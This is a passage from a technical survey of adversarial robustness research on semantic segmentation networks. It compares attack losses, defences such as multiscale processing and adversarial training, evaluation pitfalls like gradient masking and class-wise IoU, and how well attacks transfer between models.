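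Two details weaken this comparison. Arnab and colleagues had to retrain PSPNet for the photographs because the public version had been trained on the test images. Their graphics card could process only one image at a time during training, instead of the original 16, and their copy scored 79.0% on a separate test set, against 85.4% for the original. On street scenes they used the public PSPNet, which was usually the most robust network, but they did not test DeepLab v2 on those images.

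### Small networks against large ones

On street scenes, Arnab and colleagues did not find that networks with few parameters were the most vulnerable, although earlier studies of image classifiers had. Such a weakness would be a problem for cars and drones, which often need small networks. The table gives the IoU ratio at ε = 8, calculated from the scores Arnab and colleagues published.

| Network | Size of the weights | Clean IoU | Single step, untargeted | Iterated, untargeted | Iterated, towards least likely class |
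|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 1.5 MB | 53.4% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| ICNet | 30.1 MB | 56.5% | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| PSPNet | 260.2 MB | 74.4% | 22% | 12% | 23% |
| DilatedNet | 512.6 MB | 62.3% | 21% | 8% | 8% |

DilatedNet has 341 times as many parameters as E-Net, but kept no more of its accuracy under the iterated attacks. It did better only against single-step noise of ε = 4 or more. Both small networks rely heavily on residual connections, which may have made up for their size.

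This finding is consistent with the earlier studies, which varied the size of one design by changing the number of filters in each layer. Arnab and colleagues compared different designs, and they concede that parameter counts are then a poor measure of capacity. Their results show that a small network need not be more fragile than a large one of another type, but not how enlarging E-Net would affect its robustness.

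They also removed DilatedNet's "context" module, a stack of dilated convolutions. The shortened network had a slightly better IoU ratio on street scenes. At ε = 8, both versions had an IoU of 13.3% under single-step untargeted noise, so the shortened network's ratio was better only because its clean IoU was lower. Under the iterated attack towards the least likely class, the shortened network's IoU was also slightly higher, at 5.3% against 4.8%.

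### Noise too faint to save

At ε = 0.25, every network lost at least 9% of its clean IoU under the untargeted attack, and E-Net, as well as FCN-8 on street scenes, lost about a quarter. The paper reports the 9% minimum for all its attacks, but in its supplement, multiscale DeepLab v2 lost only about 3% under noise aimed at the least likely class.

The result shows how sensitive the networks are to their input. But saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round the noise away, so the attack would work only if the attacker could feed fractional pixel values straight into the network.

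### Looking at the image in three sizes

Multiscale DeepLab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, using the same weights each time. It enlarges the three results to a common size and, at each pixel, keeps the most confident prediction. Using multiple scales raised IoU on the clean photographs only slightly, from 73.3% to 73.9%, but made a larger difference under attack.

Convolutional networks respond differently to the same picture at different sizes, so noise computed at one size may have little effect at another. The table gives the IoU ratio for the iterative attack that targets the least likely class, at ε = 8.

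| Noise computed on | Network at 50% | Network at 75% | Network at 100% | Multiscale network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% size | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| 75% size | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% | 90.2% |
| 100% size | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% | 91.9% |
| All three sizes | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% | 21.5% |

Noise computed at full size ruins the full-size network but leaves the multiscale network with 91.9% of its accuracy. When the attacker computes the noise on the multiscale network itself, that network keeps only 21.5%, six points more than the 15.5% for the single full-size network. Multiscale processing therefore adds little protection against this second attack, evidently because one noise pattern can work at all three sizes at once.

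The benefit was larger against the single-step untargeted attack, with ratios of 53.1% for the multiscale network and 37.7% at full size. This gap of 15 points shrinks to six against the iterated attack, possibly because a single step follows one gradient that has to work for all three sizes, while the iterated attack can adjust at later steps.

Arnab and colleagues repeated the test on FCN-8, which was trained on images of one size. Adding the other sizes after training raised its ratio from 28.9% to 47.8% under the single-step untargeted attack, and from 15.3% to 20.0% under the iterated one. The gain therefore comes from multiscale processing and does not require multiscale training.

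### A smoother map and a hidden gradient

CRF-RNN consists of FCN-8 followed by a *conditional random field* (CRF), a step that adjusts the labels by penalising every pair of pixels with different labels. The penalty is larger if the two pixels are close together or have similar colours, so isolated wrong labels tend to disappear.

CRF-RNN, which smooths its predictions, kept noticeably more of its accuracy than FCN-8 under untargeted attacks on the photographs. Arnab and colleagues found that increasing the smoothing did not make the network more robust, although one might expect smoothing to remove the effect of adversarial noise, which usually varies sharply from pixel to pixel. Robustness was associated with confidence instead. The average probability of the predicted label was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN-8.

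An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss on the network's predicted labels. Each pixel's gradient has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of its label, so it shrinks as p rises. At the average p for each network, 1 − p is 0.009 for CRF-RNN and 0.048 for FCN-8, which makes the gradient about five times smaller for CRF-RNN.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every pixel's contribution equally would not change the noise. Uneven shrinking probably matters more. Suppose 990 pixels have a confidence of 99.99% and 10 have a confidence of 50%. The confident pixels contribute a total of about 0.1 and the uncertain ones a total of 5, so the ten uncertain pixels largely determine the noise.

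This is a case of *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term for a defence that lacks useful gradients for computing an attack. The damaging noise still exists, but the usual method fails to find it. Of the nine defences for image classifiers they examined, seven depended on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the other partially.

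Arnab and colleagues got around the CRF in two ways. They first computed single-step noise on FCN-8, which has no CRF, and added it to the images given to CRF-RNN. This did more damage than noise computed on CRF-RNN itself. An attacker who knows the whole network can also get around the CRF by leaving out this last stage when computing the gradient.

Other attacks steered pixels towards the least likely class. A confident network gives that class a very low probability, so the loss starts high and the gradient is strong. Under these attacks, CRF-RNN was barely more robust than FCN-8. Adding a CRF to DeepLab v2 gave the same pattern, although that CRF was not used in training. The CRF still helped on clean images, raising the IoU of multiscale DeepLab v2 from 73.9% to 74.9%.

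An attacker with full knowledge of a network should be able to fool it at least as well as noise made on another network does. Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a warning sign of gradient masking. Another sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterated one, which happened on the street scenes. At ε = 32, untargeted noise cut PSPNet's IoU to 1.9% after one step but only to 4.3% after 36 steps.

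Arnab and colleagues suspect that something about Cityscapes, perhaps its lack of variety, makes networks vulnerable to single-step attacks. The step rule may also have contributed. With 36 steps of 1, a pixel value can reach the limit of 32 only if at least 34 steps go in the same direction, whereas FGSM uses the full budget in one step. The iterated attack may have had too few steps, in which case PSPNet's score at this budget is weak evidence of its robustness.

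### Compression, blur and colour changes

If resizing an image can spoil the noise, other changes might too. Arnab and colleagues tested this in the longer preprint of their paper, though not in the conference version, by altering each attacked photograph before passing it to multiscale DeepLab v2. They tried JPEG compression at a random quality, random blur, random colour shifts, and conversion to grey with a random mix of the three colour channels. On clean photographs, these changes moved the IoU by at most about 2%.

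The first test used ordinary adversarial noise, computed without accounting for how the image would be altered. Against this noise, JPEG compression raised IoU under attack from 15.5% to 47.7%, and the other three alterations also helped.

They then assumed that the attacker knows which kind of alteration the defender uses, but not its random settings. The attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT) against the defence, averaging the gradient over ten random versions of the alteration at every step. JPEG compression is harder to attack because it rounds values, and rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker therefore applies the real compression in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues explain that this works because the compressed image is close to the original.

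The table gives IoU at ε = 8 for the iterated attack towards the least likely class. The last column shows the lowest score across the study's five kinds of noise, which are ordinary noise and noise averaged over each of the four alterations.

| Alteration before the network | Ordinary noise | Noise averaged over this alteration | Lowest score from any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% | 17.2% |
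| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Random grey | 25.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| None | 15.5% | – | 11.6% |

Averaging removes most of the protection. JPEG compression appeared to add 32 points, but it adds only four when the attacker accounts for it, and random grey then scores slightly below the unprotected network.

In the last column, noise averaged over JPEG compression reduced the score of the network *without* compression to 11.6%, below the 15.5% from ordinary noise aimed directly at that network. Ordinary noise was therefore not the strongest attack available, and the 15.5% baseline was too high. Against the lower baseline, the four alterations still add between two and seven points, which is somewhat more than in the direct comparison but far less than in the first column.

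Keeping the alteration secret might help, but not reliably. Noise averaged over JPEG compression left an IoU of 50.0% when the network converted the image to grey instead. But noise averaged over random grey worked against all four alterations, leaving an IoU between 13.6% and 22.4%, so an attacker who happened to choose it would not need to know which alteration the defender used.

Noise made for one kind of change often fails under another, which may also help explain why printed patterns lose strength outdoors.

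### Newer networks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 76 trained segmentation models and image sets that included everyday and street scenes. It ran three untargeted iterated attacks, each adding noise over the whole image in up to 20 steps, and scored every model by its worst result.

At ε = 8, almost all the models failed completely, so the benchmark results could not show whether robustness was related to clean accuracy. When the attacks limited the overall size of the noise instead of the largest change to any value, the differences between models were clearer, and the more accurate models tended to be more robust.

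Design mattered more than size. The number of parameters was only weakly linked to robustness, and Mask2Former was more robust than InternImage despite having far fewer parameters. This agrees with what Arnab and colleagues found for E-Net and DilatedNet. Their advice to prefer multiscale DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses is harder to defend, because even that network kept only about a fifth of its accuracy under an iterated attack at ε = 8.

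## How strong must a test be before a robustness score can be trusted?

A robustness score is the accuracy that a model keeps under the attacks a researcher has tried. A stronger attack may find worse noise within the same budget, so the score is only an upper limit on what the model can withstand. Arnab and colleagues ran attacks of ten steps at ε = 8, with a method made for image classifiers. Since 2022, several groups have used hundreds of steps and attacks designed for segmentation. Under these tests, some models that had looked fairly robust after ten steps fell to an mIoU of almost zero.

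All these tests added noise to the whole image, and the images were everyday photographs or street scenes. The attacker knew the model's weights and tried to make the model mislabel as many pixels as possible, with any wrong label.

### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the image's one label is wrong, but an attack on a segmentation model has to continue after some pixels are wrong. Those pixels influence the noise more than the pixels that are still labeled correctly. Nesti and colleagues also had to solve this problem for their patches.

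The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a pixel's correct class. With this loss, each pixel's gradient is weighted by 1 − p. If pixel A is already wrong, with p = 0.02, and pixel B is still correct, with p = 0.90, A gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.10. When their gradients conflict, the attack changes the image to increase A's loss, and B stays correct.

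The loss also grows more from useless changes than from useful ones. Lowering A's probability from 0.02 to 0.002 adds 2.3 to the loss without creating a new error. Lowering B's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 would probably change its label but adds only 0.8.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proved that this holds however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With K classes, the gradient over all the class scores of a pixel satisfies

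K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖gradient‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both limits rise as p falls, so the most thoroughly wrong pixels have the most influence.

### Giving the correct pixels more weight

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) split the loss into two parts and changed their weights during the attack:

J = (1 − λ)/N · Σ over correct pixels (−log pᵢ) + λ/N · Σ over wrong pixels (−log pᵢ), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

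Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. By the last step λ is almost ½, so correctly and wrongly classified pixels count about equally. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) in effect keeps λ at 0 throughout. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well, because pixels the attack ignores can return to their correct labels.

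Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to the hard switch between the two groups. When a pixel's probability slips from 0.51 to 0.49 and its label changes, its weight in SegPGD can jump from 1 to 0, and the direction of the attack may swing back and forth. They multiplied each pixel's loss by a smooth weight instead:

weight = cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) = pᵢ(correct class) / ‖pᵢ‖

The weight is the cosine similarity between the model's list of class probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With two classes, if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the weight falls only from 0.72 to 0.69.

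Croce and colleagues used two other losses. *Masked cross-entropy* ignores every pixel the model already misclassifies, as DAG does. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. It cannot exceed about 0.69 for any pixel, so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ · p · log((1 + p)/p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, and it approaches zero as p does.

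The newest of these attacks makes the weighting adjustable. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, used the loss

J_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). Pixels with a probability of around (1 − q)/(2 − q) pull hardest. At q = −2 that is 0.75, at q = 0 it is 0.5, and as q approaches 1 the loss turns back into cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues found that the best q depended on the model, the images and the budget, so they moved it steadily from −2 to 1 during each attack.

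The table applies the formulas to pixels A and B. The CosPGD values are calculated with all the remaining probability in a single rival class and with the weight treated as fixed during each step.

| Loss | Pull of A (wrong) | Pull of B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.980 | 0.100 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.100 |
| SegPGD, step 51 of 100 | 0.245 | 0.075 |
| CosPGD | 0.020 | 0.099 |
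| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.100 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| TsallisPGD, start (q = −2) | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| TsallisPGD, midway (q = −0.5) | 0.003 | 0.085 |

With SegPGD, pixel B outweighs pixel A for only the first 19 of 100 steps. After that, the attack again focuses mostly on A, which is already misclassified.

Agnihotri and colleagues ran three attacks on an undefended DeepLabV3 network with PASCAL VOC photographs, each for 100 steps at ε = 8. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with plain cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%. These differences hardly matter here, since any of the three attacks ruins the segmentation map, but they matter much more when a network resists attack.

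### Several attacks are better than one

No single loss was best in every case, so Croce and colleagues combined three attacks into an ensemble called SEA. It runs each attack for 300 steps and keeps the worst result for the model. The attacks use the Jensen–Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy, and a version of masked cross-entropy that gives rare classes more weight.

The third attack targets mIoU, which an attacker cannot optimise one image at a time because researchers usually compute it from all the test images together. The IoU of a class can never exceed the share of that class's pixels that the model labels correctly, so lowering this share for every class forces mIoU down too. Croce and colleagues therefore divided each pixel's loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training images.

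The attack also starts with a noise limit above the budget and lowers it in stages. For a budget of 8, each run takes 90 steps with a limit of 16, 90 with a limit of 12 and 120 with a limit of 8, clipping the noise to the new limit at each change. This prevented the search from getting stuck and worked better than more steps or new random starts.

The next table gives the mIoU on PASCAL VOC photographs of a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained to resist noise. Its clean mIoU is 75.2%. The last row comes from Croce and colleagues, and the others come from Matyasko and colleagues, who gave each attack 300 steps and the same search method.

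| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.5% | 45.8% | 23.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 64.8% | 41.5% | 15.2% |
| CosPGD | 65.0% | 40.1% | 12.6% |
| SegPGD | 64.7% | 39.1% | 11.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 65.8% | 40.4% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 64.7% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| SEA ensemble | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |

At ε = 4, the choice of attack makes almost no difference. At ε = 12, cross-entropy alone leaves four times the mIoU that the ensemble does. TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the single attacks over 21 combinations of model and budget, but its lead here is small. The ensemble clearly beats it at the two larger budgets, but uses three times as many steps.

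Part of the benefit comes from the search rather than the loss. At ε = 12, Croce and colleagues reduced this network's score to 26.4% using CosPGD with ordinary fixed steps. Matyasko and colleagues reduced it to 12.6% using CosPGD with their improved search, though the two groups also wrote their own code for the attack.

*Minimum-noise* attacks, such as ALMA prox by Rony and colleagues, have no fixed noise budget. They search for the faintest noise that makes a model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. Croce and colleagues compared this approach with fixed-budget attacks on 160 photographs, counting the images on which each attack could not reach 99% within a given budget. The results were similar on an ordinary network. On the robust UPerNet at ε = 32, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images and masked cross-entropy on none, even though ALMA prox ran for more steps (500 versus 300). They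 used ALMA prox's default settings, so some tuning might narrow the gap. For now, if a minimum-noise attack finds that a robust network can be fooled only with a lot of noise, that is weak evidence that no fainter noise would work.

### Training on attacked images

The main way to make a segmentation network robust is *adversarial training*. The training program attacks each image using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked image correctly:

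min over weights θ of E[ max over noise within ε of J(θ, x + noise, y) ]

In adversarial training, an inner attack with k steps makes each pass through the training images take k + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Three steps take four times as much, and seven take eight times as much. Running 300 steps inside the training loop would be impractical, so the networks learn from weak attacks.

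Xu, Zhao and Jia published an early method of this kind, DDC-AT, in 2021. Gu and colleagues later trained networks with SegPGD and with plain PGD. All three methods used half clean and half attacked images, and the resulting networks were nearly as accurate on clean images as ordinary networks.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found this suspicious in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off*, because robust image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy. They ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. The set contained an earlier, four-loss version of SEA, DAG with two step sizes, two minimum-noise attacks and two new attacks with adaptive steps.

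The table gives mIoU scores for PSPNet networks at ε = 8. The first three scores in each row come from Gu and colleagues and the last from Halmosi and colleagues.

| Training method | Images | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Ten attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | PASCAL VOC | 75.9% | 28.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | Cityscapes | 71.9% | 24.4% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | PASCAL VOC | 74.5% | 20.0% | 13.9% | 0.1% |
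| PGD, 3 steps | Cityscapes | 71.3% | 28.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | PASCAL VOC | 75.4% | 26.6% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | Cityscapes | 71.0% | 33.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is not fully comparable with the others. Halmosi and colleagues left out refinements that the earlier groups had used when producing their maps, so DDC-AT scored only 67.5% on clean PASCAL VOC images in their test. The SegPGD weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own copy, which reached just 51.6% on the same images and may not represent the original well. The DDC-AT result is more reliable because they used the published weights. Croce and colleagues also tested DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC, where SEA reduced its score to 0.1% at ε = 2.

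DDC-AT gave some protection at very small perturbation budgets. Under TsallisPGD at ε = 0.5, the DDC-AT network still scored 10.3% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary PSPNet.

Halmosi and colleagues attribute the lack of robustness to the clean half of the training images. When they trained only on attacked images, the networks kept some robustness but became much less accurate on clean images. A DeepLabV3 network trained this way with SegPGD kept an mIoU of 20.7% on Cityscapes under all ten attacks, but its clean mIoU was 33.3%, half the 67.0% of an ordinary network.

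The individual results show why the test needed a varied set of attacks. For that network, plain cross-entropy with adaptive steps did more damage than any attack from the SEA ensemble. For a network trained on PGD noise alone, the Jensen–Shannon attack was the strongest. So the argument against cross-entropy explains why it is often inefficient, but doesn't justify leaving it out of a test.

### Starting from a robust backbone

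Segmentation networks usually start from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Croce and colleagues started from classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, then trained the whole network only on images attacked at ε = 4. The table gives mIoU under SEA for a UPerNet on PASCAL VOC.

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Passes through the training images | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
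|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

With five attack steps, 50 training passes starting from the robust classifier gave almost exactly the same result as 300 passes starting from an ordinary one. Counting the attack steps, the 50 passes take six times the compute of 50 passes of ordinary training, while the 300 passes take 36 times. These figures leave out the compute for the robust classifier itself, which the same three researchers had trained and released in earlier work.

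On PASCAL VOC, the robust UPerNet's clean accuracy is about two points below an ordinary one's, which supports Croce and colleagues' claim that the gain in robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly. On the everyday scenes of ADE20K, the same design's clean accuracy fell much more, from 41.1% to 31.7%.

These networks were also more robust than the others in tests by Halmosi and colleagues. The UPerNet with 34.6% in the table kept 32.8% under the ten combined attacks. A slightly larger version scored 36.4% under SEA and 32.7% under the ten attacks. No other network in these strong tests kept as much mIoU at ε = 8, and Matyasko and colleagues still used the smaller UPerNet as their robust PASCAL VOC model in 2026. But the larger version kept only 6.2% at ε = 12, and the best network on ADE20K kept only 5.4% at ε = 8.

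### EroSeg-AT and the ten-step habit

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* proposes a newer training method, EroSeg-AT. Its attack first targets correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then raises this threshold at every step:

τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack quickly spreads from uncertain pixels to confident ones. It gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. TsallisPGD instead starts with confident pixels and gives uncertain ones more weight later. Neither paper compares the two attacks.

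The table shows DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8, with seven attack steps in training. RP-PGD is another recent attack designed for segmentation.

| Training method | Clean mIoU | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 37.2% | 25.1% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 39.1% | 26.0% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

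EroSeg-AT has the highest score in every column, and its lead in clean accuracy is useful. Under attack, it leads RP-PGD by less than one point, while ten more attack steps lowered every network's score by at least 12 points. The scores were still falling fast when the test ended, so it is hard to tell where they would settle. EroSeg-AT's training objective also mixes clean and attacked images, as did those of the methods whose scores fell to zero. EroSeg-AT might do better than those methods, but showing that would require a test as strong as SEA.

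A short test can even rank models in the wrong order. After ten attack steps on Cityscapes, the PSPNet trained with PGD looked more robust than the one trained with DDC-AT, at 28.8% against 24.4%. After 100 steps, the PGD-trained network scored 4.0% and the DDC-AT network 13.0%. Agnihotri and colleagues found a similar reversal between two architectures on PASCAL VOC, where PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD but less robust after five or more.

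The early finding by Arnab and colleagues that ordinary networks are fragile still holds, because a longer attack can only add to the damage. Their ranking of the architectures is much less certain, because multiscale DeepLab v2's lead over PSPNet in a ten-step test might not last through 300 steps with a better loss.

Croce and colleagues tested their own attack with checks that other researchers could repeat. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 300 lowered the scores substantially, but going from 300 to 500 changed them by only about 0.1 points. Repeating the attack from different random starts gave nearly the same results. Larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero, which suggests that the gradients were usable and not just masked. They still recommend adding a strong black-box attack, because SEA relies on gradients throughout and could overstate the robustness of a defence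 that masks them.

### How a good score can hide a lost object

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the score overlooks the damage. Researchers normally compute the IoU of a class by adding up its pixels over the whole test set:

class-wise IoU = (sum of overlaps in all images) / (sum of unions in all images)

Suppose one photograph contains a boat of 50,000 pixels and another a boat of 500. Under attack, a model still segments the large boat perfectly but misses the small one entirely. The class-wise IoU for boats across both photographs is 50,000/50,500, or 99%. Computing the IoU for each photograph and then averaging gives 50%.

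Halmosi and colleagues reported both kinds of average. Under the ten attacks, the robust UPerNet had a class-wise mIoU of 32.8% but an image-wise mIoU of 13.2%, down from 74.1% on clean images. Leaving out the background lowered the image-wise figure to 7.3%. In their examples, the attacks removed small birds completely from the segmentation but left most of a large bird. They suggest that the network learns to protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

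Pixel accuracy is even more misleading, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC test images. A PSPNet trained only on SegPGD noise still labelled 46% of all pixels correctly under the ten attacks, but only 9% of object pixels.

Image-wise averaging does not solve the problem when one image contains many objects of the same class. If a satellite tile shows 40 buildings of equal size and an attack erases one, the building IoU for that tile is still 97.5%. To learn whether an attacker could hide that building, a tester has to run a targeted attack on it and check whether it is still on the map. SEA is untargeted, and Croce and colleagues left a targeted version for later work.

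## Does an attack work on a model the attacker has not seen?

An outsider seldom has the weights of the target model, and may have to compute the noise on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. In published tests, noise over the whole image often damaged the output of a second model, especially one with the same backbone, but it seldom produced the false map that the attacker wanted. Patches hardly transferred between models in a 2025 test on driving models.

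Attacks that only need to make the segmentation wrong transfer to unseen models more easily than attacks that must produce a chosen output, because more outputs count as success. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so any of 18 wrong labels at a pixel counts as damage, while only one label matches the target map.

### The backbone matters more than the task

Xie and colleagues used DAG to compute noise for everyday photographs on one network, then gave the noisy photographs to another. The table shows mIoU on PASCAL VOC. They did not use the two DeepLab networks to compute the noise.

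| Noise computed on | FCN-Alex | FCN-VGG | FCN-VGG, larger training set | DeepLab, VGG16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 48.04% | 65.49% | 67.09% | 70.72% | 76.11% |
| FCN-Alex | 3.98% | 64.82% | 66.54% | 70.18% | 75.45% |
| FCN-VGG | 46.21% | 4.09% | 16.36% | 45.16% | 73.98% |
| Both, added together | 4.83% | 4.23% | 17.59% | 43.95% | 73.26% |

Noise made to attack FCN-VGG severely reduced the accuracy of the same design trained on more images. It lowered the accuracy of the VGG-based DeepLab by over 25 points, but that of the ResNet-based DeepLab by only about two. FCN-Alex and FCN-VGG have the same overall design but different backbones, and noise made for either one had almost no effect on the other.

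A shared backbone helped noise transfer even between networks built for different tasks. Noise computed on a VGG16-based object detector, which draws boxes around objects, reduced FCN-VGG's mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06% on a subset of the photographs. Noise from FCN-Alex, a segmentation network, reduced it only to 54.08%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier findings that related architectures have similar adversarial perturbations.

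Developers usually start from an already trained classifier, so the VGG-based networks probably had the same initial weights as well as the same backbone design. These tests can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the design.

### What adding noises can do

Noise from one backbone hardly affected another, so Xie and colleagues suggested that different networks produce roughly *orthogonal* noise, meaning the patterns point in unrelated directions. If so, an attacker could add two patterns together without either weakening the other. The last row of the table supports this, because the sum of the two patterns brought both FCN-Alex and FCN-VGG below 5%. Shuffling the combined noise removed almost all the damage, as it had for the separate patterns.

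Adding the two noise patterns together gave only a small gain on a network outside the pair. The separate patterns lowered the ResNet-based DeepLab's score by 0.66 and 2.13 points, and their sum lowered it by 2.85. The combined noise let one image fool both known backbones, but it did not reveal a weakness that all three networks shared.

The patterns worked better against an object detector based on ResNet-101. The most damaging single pattern lowered its mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, from 80.20% to 73.86%. Four patterns combined, from two detectors and two segmentation networks, lowered it to 64.52%. The test used only 110 photographs, and the detector still found most objects, but it shows that combining patterns from several networks can strengthen an attack even when none of those networks has the target's backbone.

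### Damage without control

In the first of two transfer tests, Metzen and colleagues added their universal noise, at ε = 10, to street scenes from CamVid. They kept the FCN-8 network for which they had computed the noise on Cityscapes. The noise hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and changed the labels of 20.4% of background pixels, compared with 92% and 14% on new Cityscapes images. Another noise pattern, designed to make the network output a single fixed map, produced the intended label on 78% of pixels, down from 91%. They call the decrease small, although the share of background pixels with changed labels rose by nearly half.

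The CamVid test shows that the noise can work on another collection of street images, but the attacker still needs the model's weights to compute it. The second test used a different model, PSPNet. Adding the fixed-map noise to Cityscapes images reduced PSPNet's IoU with the correct maps from 75.8% to 8.8%. Its IoU with the attacker's map was only 9.5%, and some of that overlap may have existed before the attack. The noise therefore transferred to PSPNet only as an untargeted attack.

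The study did not test the pedestrian-hiding noise on PSPNet. If it behaved like the fixed-map noise, it would corrupt the whole segmentation map instead of removing only the pedestrians, and an operator would be much more likely to notice.

This distinction explains most of the apparent conflict with *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which reported that segmentation attacks barely transfer. The researchers trained three copies of a dilated residual network (DRN) on street scenes, each from different random starting weights. They then computed noise for each image to make one copy output a map in the shape of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty. At least 96% of pixels took the intended label on that copy, but the cat rarely appeared on the other two.

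Xiao and colleagues scored the overlap with the cat map, leaving out pixels where the cat map and the correct map agreed. The noise that nearly destroyed PSPNet's output would also count as a failure by that measure. Their result is strong evidence that a chosen map does not transfer, since it failed to transfer even to a network of identical design, but it is little evidence about whether damage transfers. They found the same pattern with other architectures, target maps and street scenes.

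They attribute the failed transfer to segmentation itself, because targeted noise did transfer between image classifiers with the same architectures. They suggest that each copy of a segmentation network may use the context around a pixel differently, so noise that exploits one copy's use of context may not work on another. However, the comparison is uneven because their classifiers sorted handwritten digits and tiny photographs into ten classes, so the attacker had to control one label per image instead of a detailed map of labels.

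### Stronger noise and changing image sizes

A likely reason the ResNet-based DeepLab lost only two points in 2017 is that Xie and colleagues used faint noise, typically less than one level per pixel. Their attack, DAG, stops when the noise is just strong enough to fool the source network. The measure cannot explain the small loss, because they measured damage too.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) published *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* a year before SegPGD. They allowed changes of up to about 7.7 levels, ran the attack for far longer, and also computed untargeted noise for each image. The table shows mIoU on PASCAL VOC, first with the image kept at one size during the attack and then with its size changed randomly at each step.

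| Noise computed on | Image size during the attack | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 78.55% | 79.11% | 78.17% | 80.55% |
| FCN-8, VGG16 | Fixed | 29.79% | 40.32% | 31.95% | 41.19% |
| FCN-8, VGG16 | Varied | 12.21% | 20.38% | 9.69% | 23.70% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Fixed | 5.09% | 37.06% | 6.57% | 38.98% |
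| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Varied | 2.07% | 16.10% | 2.56% | 18.57% |

The backbone again mattered more than the rest of the network. With a fixed image size, noise computed on a PSPNet with ResNet-50 reduced the score of a DeepLabV3 with the same backbone to 6.57%, but left a PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101 at 37.06%. However, noise computed on a VGG-based network now greatly reduced the scores of all the ResNet-based networks, so using a different backbone gives little protection against stronger noise.

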